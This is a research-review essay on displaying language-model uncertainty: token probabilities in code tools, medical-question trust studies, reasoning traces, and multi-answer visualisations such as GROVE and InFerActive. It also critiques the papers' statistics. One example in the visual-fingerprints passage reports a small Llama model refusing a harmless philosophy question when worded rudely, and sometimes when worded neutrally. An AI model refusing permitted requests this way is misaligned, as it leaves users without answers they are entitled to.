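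Token probability had an AUROC of 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.52 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. Small predictors trained on repaired programs reached 0.74 to 0.79. They use a separate open model to process the finished code, so they could also work for closed models that return no logprobs. But when Gros and Devanbu trained the predictors only on other kinds of problems and tested them on functions from real software projects, AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.60. For GPT-4o, the predictors were hardly better than token probability, which had an AUROC of 0.58 on the same functions. The predictors are promising, but a tool would probably need to train them on code similar to its users' own.

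In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) looked at the least probable tenth of the tokens in each program. On one set of simple exercises, these tokens had an average probability of 0.70 in CodeLlama's working programs and 0.65 in its failing ones. On harder tasks that used many software libraries, the working programs had the lower average, 0.60 compared with 0.73. A display that coloured improbable tokens would have made the working programs look worse than the failing ones on these tasks. The study's four models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

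*Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025) cites some contrary evidence, a study of code completion in which uncertain tokens were much more likely to be wrong. If that study counted a token as wrong whenever it differed from the original code, a new variable name would count as an error even in a program that works.

Uncertainty may be better for finding choices that the user should make. *From Guessing to Placeholding* (2026) proposes that a model should leave a blank for the programmer where it is unsure. Entropy was much higher where human annotators put such blanks than in the rest of the code. With a blank, the programmer can also see that something is missing and doesn't have to interpret a colour.

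Evidence from everyday use suggests that raw token probabilities are a poor guide to which code suggestions programmers accept. Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, analysed over 24 million suggestions that a code editor's model had made to real users, who accepted 26% of them. They averaged the token logprobs in each suggestion, calibrated the result to predict acceptance, and measured the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected). The calibrated probabilities had an error of 0.195, slightly worse than the 0.192 (0.26 × 0.74) from predicting 0.26 every time. Acceptance isn't the same as correctness, since people reject working code and accept broken code, but a tool that used these probabilities to choose suggestions would have gained nothing.

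They also showed mock-ups of reliability colours to 153 professional developers, who gave them a median usefulness rating of 3 out of 5. In separate interviews, five developers preferred signals that covered several lines and wanted reasons more than scores, much like the participants in the earlier study.

### HiLDe: alternatives with a preview and an explanation

Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) built HiLDe, a coding assistant that meets several of these requests. HiLDe takes the most probable alternatives at each token and has the model continue each one to the end of the line. A second model explains how each line differs from the original and rates how much the difference matters. HiLDe uses these ratings to adjust each token's entropy and highlights only a handful of tokens. In early trials, highlighting by raw entropy had marked too many variable names and messages, and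 had missed popular but unsuitable functions to which the model gave high probability.

When a user chooses an alternative, the model rewrites the code that follows. Users in the trials had not expected the rest of their program to change, so HiLDe generates ten continuations and keeps the one most similar to the original. This is convenient for editing, but the result may not be typical of what the model writes after the chosen token.

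Eighteen people, mostly students, completed two security-related tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that offered up to five whole completions. Their code had 31% fewer vulnerabilities with HiLDe, an average of 2.67 compared with 3.89. For example, every solution to the password task written with the ordinary assistant stored passwords insecurely, while HiLDe listed safer functions and explained why they were safer. Participants also spent an average of 76 seconds on each suggestion before accepting it with HiLDe, compared with 36 seconds with the ordinary assistant.

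The alternatives did not cover everything. Nobody using HiLDe fully fixed a flaw that let a program open files outside its permitted folder, but one person using the ordinary assistant did after reading the documentation. The effect on trust is unclear. Anaya González and colleagues write that people trusted AI-generated code more with HiLDe, but they report averages of 3.39 with it and 3.72 without it.

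HiLDe's users chose between whole lines with explanations, so its success is consistent with other programmers' rejection of token-level alternatives. The experiment can't show how much the token probabilities contributed, because no group used HiLDe without the second model's ratings and explanations, which may account for most of the benefit. The researchers also chose tasks on which the model was likely to write insecure code, so the benefit in ordinary programming could be smaller.

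## Medical questions: word-level uncertainty and agreement with the model

Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug can't test the answer the way a programmer can test a highlighted line of code by running it, so they must either trust the answer or look elsewhere. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people this kind of decision and measured whether showing the model's uncertainty changed what they believed and how much they checked.

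Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with the help of answers that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, of which four were right and four were wrong. For example, the model wrote, correctly, that fever is not a common symptom of jock itch and, incorrectly, that US regulators had approved the drug spironolactone for acne. Links to sources and a Google search box appeared beside each answer. The participants had used language models before, most had a university degree, and none worked in medicine.

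The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four groups. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the other three saw it for each word, each step of the reasoning, or the answer as a whole. The answers were worded the same for everyone.

### From log probabilities to red words

The word-level display used the logprobs of the tokens that GPT-4o mini had written. The program ignored punctuation, averaged the logprobs of the tokens in each word, and converted the average into an uncertainty score:

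uncertainty = 1 − exp((1/n) Σ_i log p_i)

where n is the number of tokens in the word and p_i is the probability of token i. Suppose a word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.50, 0.90 and 1.00. The average logprob is about −0.27, so the display shows an uncertainty of 23%. But the chance of the model writing all three tokens is 0.50 × 0.90 × 1.00, or 45%, which would mean an uncertainty of 55%. Averaging stops long words from looking doubtful just because they have more tokens, but it can also hide a close choice at the first token.

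Darker red marked more uncertain words. Users could hover over a word to see its exact score and move a slider so that only words above a chosen uncertainty level stayed red. In Berry's example, Gemini's "concerning" would have had an uncertainty of 88%.

The other two displays used uncertainty figures that the model generated as text, not token probabilities. For the step-level display, the model divided its answer into a central claim and arguments for or against it, and generated a figure for each. The program adjusted these figures and drew the claim and arguments as a diagram of linked boxes. For the answer-level display, the model generated a single percentage, shown as a red bar.

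### More agreement, but no gain in accuracy

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the model | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Per word | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |
| Per step | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Per answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |

People who saw word-level uncertainty agreed with the model significantly more often than people who saw none. The difference was 5.6 percentage points, or less than half a question per person. Villavicencio and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.62, but the two groups' agreement rates alone give 1.31. The larger figure comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and between questions, which usually raises the ratio.

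Accuracy did not rise because the extra agreement was spread almost evenly over right and wrong answers. When half the answers are right,

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (agreement when right − agreement when wrong)

The gap between agreement with right answers and agreement with wrong answers was 31.0 points when no uncertainty was shown and 31.3 points with the word-level display, so accuracy hardly changed. The display's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, but the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, since the standard error of that comparison is about 6 points if the answers are treated as independent.

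The 51.7% agreement with wrong answers when no uncertainty was shown comes from the paper's text, but its table gives 47.2%. The text's figures for right and wrong answers average 67.2%, close to the overall 67.4%, while the table's figures average 64.6%. Using the table's figures would make the word-level display look worse, because agreement would then rise by about 11 points on wrong answers and 6 on right ones.

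The result also needs replication. The researchers compared three displays with the baseline on ten outcomes and mention no correction for the number of tests. One or two of these 30 comparisons would be expected to reach significance by chance.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level cues reassure people about individual parts of an answer, which would explain the effect if it is real. This is plausible because once the model has written that spironolactone is "an FDA-", the word "approved" is almost certain to follow, so the false part of the sentence would have little or no red. Readers may take the plain text as a sign that the claim is safe to trust, as some of the programmers did with unhighlighted code. The study didn't test this explanation. Some participants called the colours an "attention guide", and others called them "visual noise".

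### Where people checked

The step-level display didn't change agreement, but it reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without uncertainty, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The direction of this result is more reliable than its size, because the paper also reports that the step-level group clicked links for 11.8% of right answers and 20.4% of wrong ones, which average 16.1% rather than 31.8%.

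The step-level and answer-level displays may have helped people choose what to check. The step-level group searched the web for 33.9% of wrong answers and 15.7% of right ones. The answer-level group reported searching the web for 51.2% of wrong answers and 39.7% of right ones. Neither the word-level group nor the group without uncertainty showed a significant difference in searching between wrong and right answers. Both displays also lowered people's confidence in their own answers, which is reasonable given that about a third of those answers were wrong.

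Even so, neither display made people more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues give two possible reasons: the questions were hard, and models tend to understate their uncertainty. The second reason doesn't fit all the questions, because the answer-level display gave an uncertainty of 87% for one wrong answer and 75% for another. A user who reads 87% uncertainty about "No" as a 13% chance that "No" is right should answer "Yes". People who saw this display still accepted wrong answers 55% of the time, so many probably didn't read the percentage that way.

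The experiment can't show whether the size of the marked unit caused any of these differences. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the other scores came from the model's statements about itself, and each group saw a different kind of graphic. The researchers defend this design as realistic, since developers use different methods at each level. To isolate the effect of unit size, they could have averaged the same token probabilities over words, steps and whole answers and coloured the text the same way each time.

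### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Reasoning traces and explanations are other common ways to help users judge an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested them on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but probably could not solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus each time they correctly judged whether the model was right.

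| Shown with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw a trace accepted more right answers but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones, so these figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), which argues against treating traces as a model's thoughts, nevertheless cites the experiment as evidence that traces make people more likely to accept wrong answers. An argument for the answer did increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though the increase for wrong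 answers was only 3.8 points.

Showing arguments for and against the answer gave the best result on wrong answers. But each group had only 25 people, so the standard error of the 7-point improvement is also about 7 points. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

Participants' ratings don't establish that an explanation is faithful. Participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the argument afterwards, without access to the computation that produced the answer, so the argument could only make the answer easier to follow.

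*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports clearer harm from explanations in a larger experiment with 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources and contradictions within an explanation both reduced reliance on wrong answers. Contradictions help because readers can notice them without knowing the subject.

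### Information that readers miss

Token probabilities can contain information that people don't get from reading an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' token probabilities with people's judgments of the same answers. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability that GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 gave to its chosen letter. For trivia questions, they asked GPT-4o mini whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw the answer and an explanation, but not the probabilities, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

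The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This is good evidence that some probabilities are worth showing. However, each of these probabilities was for a whole answer, which the models chose from fixed labels such as A to D, or true and false. The word-level scores in the medical study had no such connection to whether the answer was correct.

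Expressing the probability in words may help. In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their estimates accordingly. The researchers then kept only the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's probability. In this subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates were better calibrated. Villavicencio and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers.

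Better estimates did not lead to better decisions, though. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A user warned that A is probably wrong still doesn't know whether to choose B, C or D. In the medical study, rejecting a wrong answer was enough to get the question right, so a reliable warning would have been more useful.

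### A display that saved time

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the display with the clearest benefit, which does much more than colour improbable words. It marks doubtful parts of a long answer, ranks them, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. These parts can be single words, sentences, passages or relations between statements that seem to conflict.

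To rank words, sentences and passages, U-Lens starts with signals recorded while the model writes, such as token probabilities. The researchers trained a small predictor on 7,059 pieces of text that another model had checked against the web. The predictor estimates the probability that a piece is factually supported, and U-Lens prioritizes pieces with low estimates. Gros and Devanbu's predictors for code work similarly.

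Eighteen people checked one long answer with U-Lens and another with a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. They could make five checks per answer before passing it to an imaginary teammate. On average, they took 22.3 minutes with U-Lens and 28.8 minutes with the simpler display, and wasted 0.13 checks on statements without errors with U-Lens, compared with 1.75. With U-Lens, they also wrote better notes for the teammate and found the work less demanding.

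Participants found errors more easily than they confirmed them. About 97% of the checks with U-Lens were on statements that contained errors, so calling every checked statement wrong would have been correct just as often. Participants' judgments were correct only 72.5% of the time, perhaps partly because they could also judge a statement impossible to verify. With the simpler display, their judgments were correct 62.5% of the time, which was not significantly different.

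U-Lens can also focus people's attention so narrowly that they miss errors in unmarked sentences. One participant said of such errors, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". The experiment compared two uncertainty displays and had no group that saw neither, so it shows the value of ranking and explaining doubtful parts, but not of showing uncertainty in the first place.

### What people think "confidence" means

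People may also misunderstand the number. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people about confidence labels on chatbot answers. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Someone who thinks 85% means the answer has already been checked has much less reason to look further than someone who expects 15 wrong answers in every 100.

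The researchers then showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each, about gardening, physics or medicine. Some saw a label, a percentage or a phrase expressing high or low confidence, and others saw sources or no indicator. The researchers assigned the confidence level at random, regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62. The random confidence level therefore affected ratings as much as correctness did, although both effects were small.

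Differences between indicator types disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. This is unsurprising, since a hint about correctness is of little use to someone who already knows. Outside an experiment, users usually have to act on their first impression.

Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting based on factuality made answers easier to check. In another, highlighting uncertain parts reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. A display that makes people more suspicious of everything can therefore look successful if researchers count only the wrong answers people reject.

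### Scores are not alternatives

None of these experiments tested the effect of showing people a list of alternative tokens. The medical study showed people how uncertain a word was, but not what the model might have written instead, which could have a different effect.

One of its wrong answers said that regulators approved the drug dupilumab for asthma "after" approving it for a sinus condition, when the asthma approval actually came first. Suppose the model had given "after" a probability of 60%. The word-level display would show 40% uncertainty regardless of whether the main alternative was "before", which reverses the claim, or "following", which leaves it unchanged. A list of alternatives would show which it was. But if the model had given "after" a probability of 99%, the list would help no more than the colour.

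A direct test could show one group the red words and another group the same red words, each with a list of alternatives they could open. Researchers would need to measure separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers, and record whether they opened the lists for the words that mattered.

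## GROVE: comparing many whole answers instead of single words

*Beyond One Output* presents GROVE, a tool that has a model answer the same prompt many times and combines the answers into one picture, so users can compare many answers instead of examining one word by word. A team at the University of Washington built it for people who write prompts and need to know how a model usually responds to them.

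The paper's main example is a prompt for a short biography of a made-up historical figure, including the person's profession and greatest contribution. The prompt doesn't suggest a name, but most of the answers are about someone called Elara, and most follow the same sentence pattern. Language models are known for often calling fictional characters "Elara Voss", a name that, according to the paper, did not appear in public records or published text before 2023. A user who read only one biography would have no reason to find the name odd.

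### Merging answers into a graph

GROVE first turns each answer into a chain of words. (Users can choose phrases or sentences instead, but not the model's own tokens, which the team couldn't access.) It then compares words from different answers and merges those that are similar enough. For word a at position i in one answer and word b at position j in another,

score = sim(a, b) − |i − j| / 20

where sim is a measure of similarity in meaning that equals 1 for identical words. For very common words such as "the", GROVE compares the neighbouring words instead. By default it merges two words when their score is above 0.5, unless this would create a loop in the graph.

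Suppose "botanist" is the seventh word of one biography and the ninth of another. The two occurrences score 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so they become one box. If "engineer" and "inventor" have a similarity of 0.6 and are four positions apart, they score 0.4 and stay separate. Even identical words stay separate when they are ten or more positions apart, which is one reason the method suits short answers with similar structures.

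Words that always follow one another then share a box, and boxes that appear in more answers are larger. GROVE also draws a separate line through the graph for each answer. Without these lines, a reader could trace a combination that the model never wrote. For example, if one biography reads "Elara Thorne was a botanist" and another "Eleanor Finch was an aviator", both pass through "was", so a reader could follow the boxes from "Elara Thorne" to "aviator". GROVE also lists the full text of every answer, and selecting one highlights its line in the graph.

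### What researchers do without such a tool

The team interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks: ten PhD students, two industry scientists and one faculty member. These researchers didn't trust single answers. Before she could automate her prompts, one researcher recruited her husband and a graduate student to run them by hand in ChatGPT hundreds of times, looking for rare behaviour. More often, the researchers read five to ten answers and formed an impression.

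They also had no shared definition of "diversity" for text. One wondered whether a model's stories about a boy and his pet count as similar if the plots differ but the boy is always named Joe and the dog is always named Fido. The answer depends on what the stories are for, so no single diversity score would have satisfied everyone.

### The graph against a plain list

In three online experiments, people recruited through a crowdsourcing platform acted as game designers. They viewed one batch of model-written descriptions of monsters and places in GROVE's graph and another in a scrolling list.

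| Task | Participants (number compared) | Accuracy with the graph, relative to the list | Time with the graph, relative to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more diverse of two sets | 47 (36) | 12 points higher | 10.9 seconds less per question |
| Answer questions about one set | 44 (26) | 5.7 points lower | 1 minute more |
| Answer questions about two sets | 40 (40) | 10 points lower | 58 seconds more |

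All three accuracy differences were statistically significant. None of the time differences were, although the first came close (p = 0.052). The second comparison is the least reliable because it excludes the 18 of 44 participants who did not complete both halves.

In the diversity task, both sets came from the same prompt at temperatures 0.1 apart. A more varied set produces a more tangled graph, so participants could compare the two shapes without reading much. The set with the higher temperature always counted as more diverse. Because the difference is so small, the other set will sometimes be more varied by chance, so some answers marked wrong may have accurately described what participants saw.

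In the other two tasks, participants had to work out details from sets of 20 answers, such as which name was most common, roughly what share mentioned a particular creature, or which of two hidden prompts had probably produced a sentence. The list worked better here, perhaps because participants could check the actual sentences.

Participants in all three experiments said the graph helped them better understand the range of answers, even in the two where they were less accurate with it. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the wrong display for detailed questions. The team recommends offering both views together, an idea that most participants liked but the experiments didn't test.

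The graph also becomes unreadable when answers are long and varied. For the prompt "tell me a story about Seattle" at temperature 1, it shows little except that the stories differ.

### A tree of probabilities instead of a sample

*InFerActive* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) draws a tree of probable continuations from the model's token probabilities instead of from a collection of finished answers. Unlike generAItor's beam search, it follows sampling settings such as temperature and top-p. Hovering over a branch shows the probability of that step and the cumulative probability of the whole path from the prompt.

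The user can mark branches as good or bad, and the tool adds up the probability of each group. Suppose a user asks how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and marks branches totalling 70% as right and 5% as wrong. The remaining 25% could be right or wrong, so the model's success rate must lie between 70% and 95%. The tree gives these firm limits only if every continuation of a marked branch deserves the same mark, while a sample of answers gives an estimate with a margin of error.

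Twelve students who knew how language models sample text tried InFerActive on answers of at most two sentences. In one task, they had five minutes to work out how often the model answered a prompt acceptably. Eleven finished with InFerActive and seven with a simpler version, and their results were also more accurate with InFerActive. In another task, they found more kinds of unsafe answers with InFerActive.

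But the simpler version was the same tree without the features that make it readable, such as merging a run of tokens into one box. The study therefore shows that those features help, but it doesn't show that a tree is better than a list of sampled answers. Hwangbo and colleagues left out the list because, in their simulations, random sampling needed over 20 times as many answers as the tree had endpoints to cover more than 80% of the probability, and over 80 times as many to cover all of it. Covering that much means seeing nearly every possible wording, which few people need. If 80% of a model's answers are right, 100 samples will estimate that share with a standard error of 4 percentage points, however many wordings there are.

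The tree also grows quickly. With three plausible tokens at each of ten steps, it has 59,049 paths. The tool also needs the model's probabilities, so in practice it requires an open-weight model. GROVE needs only the text, so it also works with closed reasoning models that return no logprobs.

### Fifty answers on one screen

Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, kept the full text of every answer on the screen and highlighted what the answers had in common. One of their displays uses the same colour for sentences with similar wording at similar points in different answers. They wanted to help people read tens to hundreds of answers, a range they call the "mesoscale".

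They tested the highlights on 24 graduate students. The highlights made no measurable difference when the students chose and edited one of nine versions of an email, probably because nine emails are few enough to read in full. The students then looked at 50 answers, half from GPT-3.5 and half from GPT-4, and listed differences between the two models. They found significantly more differences with the highlights than with a plain list. They also worked longer with the highlights, 9.7 minutes compared with 8.8, which may explain part of the gain.

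A plain list did better than GROVE's graph on details, and in another study a highlighted display did better than a plain list. This suggests that marking up the text works better than replacing it with a graph, though the two studies used different tasks.

Gero and colleagues also watched people use the displays for their own work. One participant, who was developing a prompt for feedback on journalism, found that it failed in one of 50 answers, and a single bad answer could break the web application she was planning. Several participants expected reading many answers to be overwhelming but changed their minds after trying it. Another participant, who was studying how trademarks might be confused, could not imagine reading more than 20.

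*Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison* (Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) replaces the text of longer answers with a grid of colours. Each column is one answer, and each row is a topic, a writing style or a type of formatting. In one example, the researchers asked a small Llama model a question about the philosopher G. E. Moore 100 times each in polite, neutral and rude wording. The model consistently answered the polite version and refused the rude one. Unexpectedly, it also sometimes refused the neutral version, which a user who tried each wording once could easily have missed.

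Clicking on a cell shows the answer behind it. Software sorts the sentences into topics and a language model names them, so the rows are only as good as that sorting. Alnouri and colleagues report that the topics become too narrow and sometimes noisy as the number of answers grows. They present four worked examples and no user study.

### Counting outcomes across all paths

Suppose a model has two plausible words at each of 20 positions. It can then write 2²⁰ answers, or just over a million, and there are almost as many different points at which it might have to choose a word. The alternatives lists beside one answer cover 20 of those points. How often an outcome occurs depends on all of them:

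P(outcome) = Σ P(answer)

where the sum runs over every answer that has the outcome. Resampling whole answers and counting the outcomes is enough to estimate this sum. The outcome can also be something with no position in the text, such as a refusal, a happy ending or a file in the wrong format.

A logic puzzle in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) shows the difference. Keira is the eldest child in her family and has a brother. Clarissa is the youngest in hers and also has a brother. Olive is the youngest in hers and has a sister. The puzzle asks which of them has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten GPT-4 answers printed in the paper name Keira first. A list of alternatives at the first word would probably have revealed much of this split from a single answer. It could not have shown that two of the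 eight go on to say that Clarissa has an elder brother, or that another concludes that none of the three does.

The puzzle also shows why the most common answer shouldn't be assumed to be right. Swoopes and colleagues showed 19 people, nearly all of them students, one GPT-4 answer to a question and, separately, two sets of ten. The study found no significant effect on trust, mental workload or how human the model seemed, though 19 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. *Beyond One Output* nevertheless cites the study as showing that single answers encourage undue trust.

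The participants' comments suggest that people can draw different conclusions from the same display. One who saw conflicting answers concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another took varied answers as a sign of wide knowledge. A participant who kept getting the same main answer said, "I wouldn't even check Google." Not checking would be a mistake whenever a model repeats an error, which is also when semantic entropy fails.

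### What it costs

The model has to write about 50 times as much text for 50 answers as for one, and someone then has to read it. Answers to the journalism prompt were about 250 words each, so reading 50 of them (12,500 words) would take about 50 minutes at 250 words a minute. Many people won't read even a few. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026), a study of people interpreting poems, one group could see one AI interpretation and click buttons to open two more, but many chose not to.

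Small samples also miss rare outcomes. The chance that an outcome with probability p is absent from n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an outcome with a probability of 2%, that chance is 67% with 20 answers, the number in GROVE's detailed tasks, and 36% with 50. Getting it below 5% takes 149 answers. Even when a rare outcome appears, its frequency remains uncertain. One failure in 50 answers is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 10.6%. InFerActive can show a 2% branch directly, but if the outcome is spread over a hundred branches of 0.02% each, its filters hide them.

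Finally, counting outcomes doesn't explain them. The biographies show that the model favours the name Elara, but not what in its training or network produces the preference. The graph can also suggest a false cause. Suppose most of the biographies that pass through "pioneering" end with a discovery about plants. The word may have led the model towards botany, or the name Elara may have made both more likely. GROVE merges "pioneering" from answers with different openings, so the graph looks the same in both cases. To find out which happened, someone would have to keep the opening fixed and resample with and without the word, as Bigelow and colleagues did.
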